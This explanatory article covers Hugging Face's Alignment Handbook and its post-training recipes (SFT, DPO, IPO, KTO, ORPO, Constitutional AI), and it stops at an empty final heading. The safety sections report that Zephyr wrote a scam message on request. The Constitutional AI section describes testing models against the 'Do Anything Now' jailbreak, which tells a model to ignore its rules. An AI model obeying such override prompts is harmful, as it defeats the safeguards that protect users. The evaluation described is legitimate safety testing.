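# The Hugging Face Alignment Handbook: open recipes for post-training language models

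## What is the Alignment Handbook, and why was it made?

The Alignment Handbook is a public code repository for turning a raw language model into a chat assistant. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, datasets and code, publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code, including commercially. The repository consists mostly of training scripts and "recipes". A recipe is the set of configuration files and instructions for reproducing one model. Each configuration file holds all the settings for a single training run. Someone with suitable hardware can retrain the same model, or change the data and train a different one.

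Hugging Face's H4 team, whose name stands for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", made *The Alignment Handbook*. The requested citation in its latest README lists ten authors: Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching, Nathan Lambert, Nazneen Rajani, Shengyi Huang, Kashif Rasul, Alvaro Bartolome, Carlos M. Patiño, Alexander M. Rush and Thomas Wolf. The 2023 version listed six of them (Tunstall, Beeching, Lambert, Rajani, Rush and Wolf).

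The core team was smaller than either list suggests. TechCrunch's *Hugging Face has a two-person team developing ChatGPT-like AI models* (2023) reports that H4 had two members, Tunstall and Beeching, who worked remotely from Europe with help from other Hugging Face teams and a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia A100 processors. Tunstall said the team was formed in January 2023 because ChatGPT's release late the previous year had led him and his colleagues to ask what it would take to replicate its abilities with open-source libraries and models. H4 did not sell its tools directly, but Tunstall acknowledged that they contributed to a paid Hugging Face service that advises companies on building AI systems.

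### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge but doesn't particularly dispose it to be useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, observes that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model given a question may answer it, or it may continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

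Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The InstructGPT paper supplied the three-step recipe that became standard.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.

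The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, this time for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen answer, and a rejected answer. OpenAI used these pairs to train a separate model, called the reward model, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one, and the gap between them represents how likely a person is to prefer the chosen answer.

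The last step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without it, the model could drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably, or repeat a handful of high-scoring answers.

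The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because its reward is learned from people's preferences. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is appealing partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

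RLHF was also hard to run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) described it as complex and often unstable, because a team had to train several language models and keep generating text throughout the final stage. The paper's alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), keeps the SFT stage and the preference pairs but removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. The reward model can be dropped because, under RLHF's own objective, any reward function determines the best possible language model, and a reward that ranks answers the same way can be recovered from that model. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and it makes larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the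 wrong way round.

In the paper's experiments, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and answering single-turn prompts. The largest models tested had about 6 billion parameters, so it was still unclear whether DPO would produce a good general chat model.

Collecting the preferences still cost money. AI feedback reduces that cost by having a strong language model judge the answers instead of people. H4 used AI feedback for Zephyr-7B-β, the October 2023 chat model whose training the handbook's first recipe reproduces. GPT-4 had scored the answers in the model's preference data, so the team needed no human annotation.

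### Open post-training in autumn 2023

DPO should have suited groups with little money, yet months passed before anyone outside the large companies made much use of it. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to replicate RLHF with open code, and most models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT. Lambert is an author of both the handbook and the Zephyr paper, so his account is a participant's. The comparisons in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) are consistent with it, though the team chose which models to include. Of the ten other open models in the paper's table of academic benchmarks, seven are labelled as some form of SFT. The exceptions were Meta's Llama2-Chat, which was trained with human feedback, and two sizes of Xwin-LM, which used PPO with AI feedback.

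Part of the reason was doubt about whether RLHF was needed. In *Tülu 3*, a 2024 post about a later set of open models, Lambert describes a period when the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular and many companies thought they could do without RLHF. The doubt lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

People also lacked the know-how to make DPO work. In *RLHF progress*, published on Interconnects in late November 2023, Lambert estimated that the loss function took only four to six extra lines of code, but people didn't have the right data and settings. He thought a large part of the answer was a much lower learning rate, the number that controls how far each update moves the model. Zephyr used 0.0000005, while Lambert gave the usual default as 0.0003, which is 600 times higher. He said the lower value confused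 many practitioners. He also suspected that something about UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind Zephyr, helped DPO work.

An early case suggests how useful such details were. The Allen Institute for AI copied Zephyr's DPO settings for Tülu 2, a model ten times the size, and its first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded. Lambert wrote that this had never happened to him before. He had worked on both models, which weakens the case as a test of published recipes. The Tülu team also used its own implementation of DPO rather than Zephyr's code.

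It was still unclear whether DPO was the right method to build on. In the same post, Lambert said he had not yet heard of a commercial model trained with it, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. Several experts he had spoken to thought that learning the reward and the final model at once was a fundamental limitation. H4 was documenting a method that had begun to work for small open chat models, while the leading laboratories shared little of what they did.

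According to the README released with the code in Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook* (2023), open models and datasets had mostly concentrated on SFT, although the InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers had shown significant gains from adding preferences. The README adds that there were "few public resources" on how to train such models, what data to collect, and what to measure. The handbook was meant to fill this gap with "robust training recipes that span the whole pipeline". The research papers were already public, and so was TRL, the Hugging Face library of post-training algorithms that H4 used to train Zephyr. But it was much harder to find a worked example that combined the data, the code and the exact settings.

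### The launch and its promises

According to GitHub, Hugging Face's *alignment-handbook* (2023) repository was created on 25 August 2023, before the release of Zephyr, the model that made it known. The Zephyr paper followed in late October, and its abstract already directed readers to the repository for code, models, data and tutorials. TechCrunch reported on 8 November that the handbook was out with all the source code, but the README's log dates the release of the full training code to 10 November. The log is the more reliable source.

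On the same day, H4 released No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 instructions and answers written entirely by people. The team modelled it on InstructGPT's data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists 45.6% of the examples as requests for generated text, 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as brainstorming, the same shares that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their prompts. The main change is that coding replaces OpenAI's "other" category, which made up 3.5%.

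Zephyr was trained on synthetic conversations and GPT-4's scores, not on No Robots. No Robots was meant for people who wanted to do SFT without copying another company's model. Its licence is more restrictive than the code's and forbids commercial use. According to the dataset card, models trained on it may score lower on popular chat tests than models trained on synthetic data, because the tests use GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4 tends to rate models trained on GPT output higher. The card's fields for who the annotators were and how they worked are blank.

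The November README listed four techniques on which the initial release would focus:

- supervised fine-tuning, with tips on collecting and curating one's own data;
- reward modelling, to teach a model to tell better answers from worse ones;
- rejection sampling, which the README describes as a simple way to boost an SFT model (one generates several answers, keeps the best and trains on those);
- DPO, which it calls "a powerful and promising alternative to PPO".

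After the launch, H4 added continued pretraining and ORPO. Continued pretraining is further next-token training on a new language or subject, and later versions put it first in this list, still under the words "initial release". ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage.

In the README, H4 also said it was working on a series of guides to explain how methods such as DPO work, along with lessons from gathering human preferences in practice. It reserved a folder called "chapters" in the repository for educational material. TechCrunch reported that H4 also planned to add the code for its future models as they came out. The word "handbook" makes most sense in light of the guides, which were meant to explain the reasons for the settings in the scripts and configuration files.

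### What "alignment" means here

H4 used "alignment" in the handbook's title more narrowly than AI safety researchers usually do. In safety research, the word usually concerns whether an AI system is trying to do what people want, including when it is very capable and hard to supervise. Tunstall told TechCrunch that alignment broadly means using feedback from people or other AI systems to teach language models how to behave.

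In the Zephyr paper, Tunstall and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with "intent alignment" for helpfulness, meaning that the model responds to requests in the way users want. They did not consider whether it produces harmful outputs or gives illegal advice, and left that to future work. They explain that they trained only on the outputs of existing models, and that suitable safety data of this kind is harder to curate.

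The team's name implies a broader goal, to make models "helpful, honest and harmless". These criteria come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and Ouyang and colleagues also adopted them for InstructGPT. The 2021 paper notes that they can conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something harmful. H4 faced this conflict with Zephyr and chose helpfulness. According to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card, removing the "in-built alignment" of the training datasets made the model more helpful and improved its score on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades. The card warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text when a user asks for it, but it also says that H4 "further aligned" the model with DPO. The card thus uses "alignment" in both senses, for the safeguards against harmful output that H4 removed from the data and for the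 preference training that followed.

When the Tülu 2 team compared Zephyr with other models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic text, Zephyr was the clear outlier. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, linked this to the removal of refusals and similar phrases from the training data. He did not consider it a serious fault in a model released for others to build on, and preferred to add filters to the finished chat service. That approach is defensible, but it leaves the safety work to whoever deploys the model.

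A recipe from the handbook can meet all of its own measures of success and still produce a model that complies with harmful requests. "Post-training" would have been a less ambiguous label than "alignment" for most of what the repository contains. The 2023 README does not use the term, but the July 2025 entry announces a "full post-training recipe".

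## How does a recipe train a chat model?

The Zephyr-7B-β recipe turns Mistral 7B, a base model from Mistral AI, into a chat model in two training runs. The first run is SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of synthetic conversations, and the second is DPO on UltraFeedback. H4 corrected the recipe about two months after its release.

### From a command to a training run

The repository's `scripts` folder has one Python program for each training method. The `recipes` folder has the configuration files, in a plain-text format called YAML, and `src` has the code that the scripts share. In *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, H4 gives one command for each run. With shortened file names, the SFT command is:

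```
accelerate launch --config_file HARDWARE.yaml scripts/run_sft.py TRAINING.yaml
```

Accelerate is a Hugging Face library that starts one copy of the script on each GPU and coordinates the copies. `HARDWARE.yaml` stands for the file that describes the machine. For full training, H4's file selects DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, a Microsoft method for splitting a model across GPUs. A similar file in Hugging Face's *DeepSpeed* documentation specifies one machine, eight processes, ZeRO stage 3 and 16-bit arithmetic.

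The splitting is necessary because training takes far more memory than the model itself. Mistral 7B has 7.24 billion parameters, which occupy about 14.5 GB at two bytes each. Training also stores a gradient for every parameter and the optimizer's running averages. In a common setup with the Adam optimizer, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 116 GB, which is too much for one of the 80 GB GPUs specified in H4's instructions. ZeRO-3 gives each of the eight GPUs one eighth of the total. When a GPU reaches a layer whose weights it lacks, it fetches them from the other GPUs and discards them after use.

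The script, `run_sft.py`, loads the model and the data and passes them to a trainer from TRL, which does the training. `TRAINING.yaml` stands for the file with every setting for the run, including the base model, the datasets, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). *DPO scripts*, a guide to using the handbook with another model, includes a complete training file of only about 50 lines. For the DPO run, the user runs `run_dpo.py` with a different training file.

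H4 wrote little training code. In version 0.3.0 of the handbook's code, the settings for SFT and DPO come from TRL, with a few additions for logging and naming the saved model. Relying on TRL keeps the handbook short, but a bug in TRL also affects every recipe.

Most of the shared code prepares data. It joins the messages of a conversation into one text, using a format called the chat template that marks who is speaking. It can also mix several datasets in proportions the user chooses. If the user asks for 10% of a dataset, the code takes the first 10% and shuffles afterwards, so a sample from a sorted dataset would be unrepresentative.

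### Training with less memory

The recipe has a lower-memory option for people without eight 80 GB GPUs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to some of the layers. Diehl's *Fine-tuning Large Language Models* reports that this can reduce the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times. QLoRA also stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks Mistral 7B's weights to less than 4 GB.

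H4's QLoRA commands need only one GPU. The instructions don't specify how much memory it needs, but documentation on Mintlify for Qwen-7B, a model of similar size, lists 13.9 GB for QLoRA training on 2,048-token texts, which would fit on a 24 GB consumer card. DPO probably needs more memory because it processes two answers for each prompt.

Tunstall and colleagues had not tried LoRA when they wrote the Zephyr paper, though they expected similar results from it. H4 later released QLoRA versions of both stages, using learning rates ten times higher than for full training. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-qlora* and *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* cards list rates of 0.0002 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO. The QLoRA model ranked 74.2% of held-out preference pairs correctly, compared with 75.4% for full training. This suggests a small loss of quality, but the cards include no chat benchmarks.

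### The data

UltraChat contains 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. H4 first trained on all of them. Tunstall and colleagues report that the resulting model often got capitalization wrong and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team fixed the capitalization errors, which affected about 5% of the data, and removed conversations in which the assistant disclaimed having emotions or opinions. According to Lambert's account on Interconnects, the team also selected a subset to make SFT faster, so not all of the conversations left out were faulty. About 200,000 remained.

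UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different language models. GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following. H4 took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The team wanted more varied pairs and a harder task, although always using the worst answer would have produced clearer contrasts. None of the answers came from Zephyr, so GPT-4 gave no feedback on Zephyr's own mistakes.

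### The DPO loss and β

The DPO loss follows from RLHF's objective, which trades reward against movement away from a reference model (here, the SFT model). Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that objective, in which the best model gives answer y to prompt x this probability:

```
P_best(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) × exp(reward(x,y) / β) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

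```
reward(x,y) = β × log(P_best(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)
```

The usual model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The only quantity left for each answer is its log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the best model divided by its probability under the reference. DPO puts the model in training in place of the best model and minimizes this loss for each pair:

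```
loss = −log σ( β × (chosen log-ratio − rejected log-ratio) )
```

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose training has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as probable, a log-ratio of −3. The gap between the log-ratios is 5. With β = 0.1, the margin (β times the gap) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.474. With β = 0.01, the margin is 0.05 and the loss is about 0.668, barely below the 0.693 that every pair has before training. At this β, the gap would have to reach 50 to bring the loss down to 0.474.

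A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model, because the same change in its probabilities reduces the loss by less. Lambert warns that a model with a small β can over-optimize. The learning rate and the number of updates also limit how far it moves.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so training can lower the probability of both answers as long as the rejected one falls faster. This happened with Zephyr, which became less likely to write the answers that GPT-4 preferred and much less likely to write the rejected ones. Hugging Face's model card gives the average reward, which is β times the log-ratio, for each kind of answer on held-out pairs. Dividing by β gives log-ratios of about −45 for the chosen answers and −83 for the rejected ones.

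### Settings and results

For the original model, SFT lasted one epoch at a peak learning rate of 0.00002 (2e-5), with 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. DPO lasted three epochs at 0.0000005 (5e-7), with β = 0.1 and 32 pairs per update. Tunstall and colleagues say their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, including follow-ups, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Zephyr averaged 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times the size. WizardLM-70B, another open model, scored 7.71, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 7.94. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama2-Chat-70B won 92.7% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. Zephyr was weak at mathematics and coding. It scored 12.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, according to its model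 card.

To find out which stages mattered, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch for each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because both models were trained on UltraFeedback's best answers. Imitating those answers lowered the scores, while learning to prefer them over other answers raised the MT-Bench score. This supports the paper's claim that preference training has a benefit beyond that of good examples. But the paper also says that adding DPO gave a large increase on both benchmarks, which its AlpacaEval figures don't support. The gain over SFT alone was 0.4 percentage points,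 with a standard error of about 1.2 on each score.

The model trained with DPO alone failed mainly because it had not learned the chat template. In the paper's example, it answered a riddle about a race correctly, in the same words as the model trained with both stages, but then kept printing the system, user and assistant markers instead of stopping. DPO learns from the differences between the two answers in a preference pair. Both answers use the same format, so DPO probably teaches the model little about that format, which SFT teaches directly.

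### How H4 corrected the recipe

After the release, Argilla, a data-annotation company, found errors in UltraFeedback. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed that some bad answers had the maximum overall score of 10. GPT-4's written critiques of the same answers were highly negative. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and told H4.

Tunstall and colleagues say they ranked the answers in Zephyr's data by mean score, while Argilla says Zephyr's pairs used the overall score attached to each critique. Argilla's account is more plausible because Argilla had inspected the pairs, and a wrong overall score would not have affected a mean of the separate ratings.

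Argilla then rebuilt the pairs from the mean ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of them, and ran the handbook's DPO recipe on the result. The new model, Notus, still scored almost the same as Zephyr on MT-Bench (7.30) and slightly higher on AlpacaEval (91.4%). Either the two ranking methods produce similar models, or these benchmarks are too coarse to detect the difference. In either case, the wrong labels probably did not lower Zephyr's scores much.

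H4 also found a bug in TRL's SFT trainer. An error in the learning rate scheduler, which raises and lowers the rate during a run, had ended training early. After allowing for the bug and the wrong labels, the team found that one epoch of DPO at β = 0.01 performed about as well as the original three epochs at β = 0.1. The team last updated the new models on 9 and 10 January 2024, according to Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page. H4's instructions give no benchmark scores for the comparison, and it is hard to say how much each change contributed because the team made several together.

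The model cards, including Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* for the corrected recipe, show how differently the runs went:

| DPO run | Original | Corrected, full | Corrected, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 128 | 64 |
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 78.1% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
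| Held-out loss | 0.750 | 0.504 | 0.547 |
| Log-ratio gap (margin ÷ β) | about 38 | about 100 | about 66 |

The corrected full run made fewer than 500 updates, compared with about 5,800 in the original, yet its log-ratio gap was more than twice as large, as one would expect from the arithmetic of β. The comparison is rough because the held-out pairs may have changed when H4 fixed the labels.

The original run also overfitted. Its held-out loss fell to about 0.50 early in the first epoch and then rose to 0.75, which is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model. The loss on its training pairs fell almost to zero. Zephyr still ranked most held-out pairs correctly, but it ranked the others wrongly with high confidence. Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that this did not hurt the chat scores, and they kept the three-epoch model because it had the highest MT-Bench score. Lambert was less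 sure that the extra epochs had helped, since many people consider MT-Bench differences of this size to be noise. The corrected recipe is the better starting point because it needs less compute and avoids most of the overfitting.

Other people have repeated the corrected runs. One user's rerun of *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* had a held-out loss of 0.5004, compared with H4's 0.5042. A rerun of *zephyr-7b-sft-qlora* had a loss of 0.9523, compared with 0.9502. These close matches suggest that the configuration files specify the training in enough detail to reproduce it.

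### GPT-4 as both teacher and judge

GPT-4 scored the answers that Zephyr learned from, and it also graded Zephyr on both chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, and Lambert suggested that it could count as a form of contamination that is hard to measure. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, even when they are wrong, and it is also biased towards models trained on its own output. Llama2-Chat had learned from human preferences, so this second bias could account for some of Zephyr's lead over it. The four-way comparison is less prone to this problem but not free of it, since only the models trained on UltraFeedback had learned from GPT-4's scores.

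The academic benchmarks don't depend on GPT-4's judgment, but prompts from one of them, TruthfulQA, had leaked into the UltraFeedback training data. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Zephyr scored 57.4 on it, ahead of Llama2-Chat-70B at 44.9, but Argilla considers Zephyr's score and its own model's score unreliable. The handbook's shared code has a filter that removes overlaps with HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but version 0.3.0 has no such filter for TruthfulQA.

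### Safety

Filtering UltraChat, which Lambert linked to Zephyr's poor result on ToxiGen, removed some of the caution the data would have taught, and DPO did not restore it. In one of the paper's examples, the team asked for a scam text message. Both the SFT and DPO models wrote one, but the DPO model added a note at the end saying it was for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues thought adding adversarial prompts to the DPO data would probably help.

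The preference labels may also favour helpfulness over safety. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models matched the dataset's preferred answer in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases. A scorer trained on safety data matched it in only 45.2%, slightly less often than chance. This suggests that the labels contain little safety signal, so someone who wants a cautious model can't rely on the standard UltraFeedback pairs to produce one. It is only weak evidence that the labels reward unsafe answers, since many of the prompts may have had nothing to do with safety.

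## What did the later recipes add?

Hugging Face's README lists eight releases after Zephyr-7B-β, from January 2024 to July 2025. Some mainly apply the existing methods to another base model. The more instructive ones compare preference losses, train a model to refuse harmful requests, combine SFT and preference training in one run, or train a small model to reason.

### DPO, IPO and KTO

Zephyr's original run overfitted, which happens easily with the DPO loss. UltraFeedback has a single fixed label for each pair, so the chosen answer is always preferred in the training data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer is certain to be preferred only if its reward is infinitely higher, so DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. According to *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024), the penalty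 for moving away from the reference model then stops having an effect.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from DeepMind, gives the gap a target instead:

```
IPO loss = ( gap − 1/(2β) )²
```

With β = 0.1, IPO's target is a gap of 5, where its loss is zero and DPO's is still 0.474. At a gap of 38, the average on held-out pairs in Zephyr's original run, DPO's loss would be 0.022 and IPO's would be about 1,100. A lower β still lets the model move further, since the target at β = 0.01 is 50.

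Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each answer only has to be marked good or bad, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. The name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) gives the loss, which in simplified notation is:

```
reward = β × log-ratio
loss for a good answer = w × ( 1 − σ(reward − z) )
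loss for a bad answer  = w × ( 1 − σ(z − reward) )
```

Here w is a weight that can differ between good and bad answers, and z measures how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. A good answer's reward must rise above z, so the model gains little from changes that raise the reward of every answer.

H4 compared the three losses in January 2024. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the instructions for the experiment, lists two starting points: Zephyr's SFT model with UltraFeedback, and OpenHermes-2.5, another chat model built on Mistral 7B, with preference data from OpenOrca. H4 kept the learning rate fixed and tried ten values of β for each loss: 0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. One script handles all 60 runs, changing only the loss, β and the starting point.

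H4 judged the results on MT-Bench, and accounts of them changed within two months. In January 2024, in notes on Rafailov and colleagues' paper, the blogger Leon Ericsson reported that Zephyr did best with a small β, where DPO was strongest, though KTO was better across the whole range. On OpenHermes, DPO came first, KTO second and IPO last, and the best β depended on the loss. By March, Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) said that IPO had helped Zephyr but not OpenHermes, and advised using the development version of TRL for IPO because of a "discrepancy". H4 most likely corrected TRL's IPO loss and revised its results in between, so the January ranking of IPO is unreliable.

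The finding about β is more useful than the ranking. It agrees with the corrected Zephyr recipe, which also sets β to 0.01. The ranking depends on a single learning rate and on MT-Bench differences that may be noise, and picking the best of ten runs favours scores that were high by chance.

H4 also gave KTO a limited test. Its script used a TRL option called `kto_pair`, which *Beyond Under-Alignment* describes as "a highly simplified version" of the method. Because H4 used only preference pairs, the experiment doesn't show how well KTO works with unpaired labels, which are the main reason to choose it.

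H4 said it had released a collection of the datasets and models used in the experiments, and offered the other trained models on request. In May 2024, a user reported in an issue on Hugging Face's repository that the comparison's weights could not be found. The handbook's model page on Hugging Face lists five models, none from the comparison. Other researchers can rerun the script, but that takes much more compute than testing finished models.

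### Constitutional AI

Zephyr's training had removed caution from the data without replacing it. H4's February 2024 recipe offered a way to add caution by adapting Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, the "constitution".

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) explains how H4 made the data. The team took prompts that Anthropic had collected to provoke harmful answers and gave them to Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model with few guardrails. In one example, the model was asked how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store and began with advice on choosing a target. H4 then asked the model to criticize its answer under one of the principles, for instance by discussing whether it encouraged anything illegal or dangerous. Finally, the model rewrote the answer to explain that such a theft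 is unethical and illegal.

H4 took the principles from Anthropic's published example. It also had to show the model sample dialogues, because the model tended to open its revisions with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response".

Each exchange can supply training data for both SFT and DPO. In SFT, the model learns to give the revised answer to the original prompt. In DPO, the revised answer is the chosen response and the first answer is the rejected one. H4 had about 42,600 exchanges and used half for each method. H4 used DPO for the second stage, in which Anthropic's original method trains a reward model and uses reinforcement learning.

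H4's shortcut assumes that every revision is better than the first answer. The team acknowledges that the model sometimes fails to detect that an answer breaks the principles, so some examples in the data have the wrong label or two bad answers.

H4 trained the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat mixed with the revised answers, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback mixed with the new pairs. To test safety, the team gave each model ten harmful prompts held out of training and counted how often it avoided undesirable content. The team repeated the test with a system prompt asking for safe behaviour, and with a jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tells the model to ignore its rules.

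| Model | No extra prompt | Safety prompt | DAN | Safety prompt and DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The new data clearly helped on direct requests of this kind, while the safety prompt didn't help the baseline. DPO added no measurable improvement over SFT. With only ten prompts, the difference under DAN could be due to chance. The prompts also came from the same source as the training data, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of harmful request.

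The safety data did not seem to make the models less helpful. Adding 15% of it raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The post gives this share as about 32,000 examples, but that is more than the whole SFT half, so the correct figure is probably 3,200. H4 suggests that the SFT model picked up some helpfulness from Mistral 7B Instruct, which generated the answers. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. In March 2024, a user opened an issue saying that the released models did not reach the reported MT-Bench scores.

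H4 made a second version to show that users can write their own principles. To imitate xAI's Grok assistant, it changed two principles to ask for sarcasm and humour. After SFT and DPO, this model avoided undesirable content in 9 of 10 cases under DAN. But H4 found it over-trained and too snarky, and recommended the SFT version, which avoided such content in 7 of 10.

Some revisions in the data for this version went wrong. One revised answer insults a user who had only asked for a "Hispanic Word of the Day". Another mocks someone asking about the best time to rob a convenience store, then recommends going at night.

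Someone who reuses H4's data can run the recipe without a large cluster. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, adapted it to SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on one 24 GB GPU. They used QLoRA and cut the SFT data to about 7,000 records, and each stage took a little over an hour. They left the evaluation for a later post, so their report doesn't show whether the resulting model is safer.

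### New base models and a new language

H4 released two recipes in March 2024. Zephyr 7B Gemma applies AI feedback to Gemma 7B, a base model from Google. StarChat2 15B, built on the open code model StarCoder2, is an assistant for coding, which had been one of Zephyr's weak areas.

Another recipe, `gpt2-nl`, demonstrates continued pretraining. It starts from GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, and continues next-token training on Dutch text before SFT and DPO. The Dutch pretraining comes first because SFT and DPO use far less text and are poor ways to teach a language. GPT-2 is too small to make a good assistant, so the recipe is mainly useful as a template for other languages or specialist subjects. Settings that work for GPT-2 may not work for other models. In April 2024, a user reported unstable results from continued pretraining at a learning rate of 0.00002, the rate Zephyr used for SFT.

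### ORPO and Zephyr 141B

In April 2024, H4 released Zephyr 141B with Argilla and KAIST, the South Korean university where ORPO was developed. The base model was Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them for each token, judging by Zephyr's full name.

ORPO trains the base model directly on preference pairs. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a weighted preference term:

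```
odds(y) = P(y|x) / ( 1 − P(y|x) )
preference term = −log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )
ORPO loss = SFT loss on chosen answer + λ × preference term
```

P(y|x) is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean), so long answers don't automatically score lower. The weight λ sets how much the preferences count.

If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2, their odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is about 2.67. Its logarithm is 0.981, σ(0.981) is 0.727, and the preference term is −log 0.727, or about 0.318. The SFT loss is −log 0.4 = 0.916 per token. With λ = 0.1, the preference term would add only 0.032, so the model would still learn mostly by imitating the chosen answer.

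The preference term is needed because SFT has no examples of what to avoid, and training on good answers can also make bad answers in a similar style more likely. The preference term makes the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones. The SFT term teaches the chat template, which the Zephyr team's DPO-only model had failed to learn.

ORPO also needs no reference model. A frozen copy of a 141-billion-parameter model takes up about 282 GB at two bytes per parameter. DPO can avoid keeping that copy in memory by calculating the reference probabilities before training, but this requires an extra pass through the data.

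In the overview to its series on RLHF alternatives, Argilla says that ORPO training on only 7,000 examples from its Capybara preference dataset gave results comparable to Zephyr's. UltraFeedback is about nine times that size. Argilla made the dataset and helped build the model, so it had an interest in the result, and it said it still planned larger experiments. The comparison also can't separate the effect of ORPO from that of the data.

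### From SmolLM to SmolLM3

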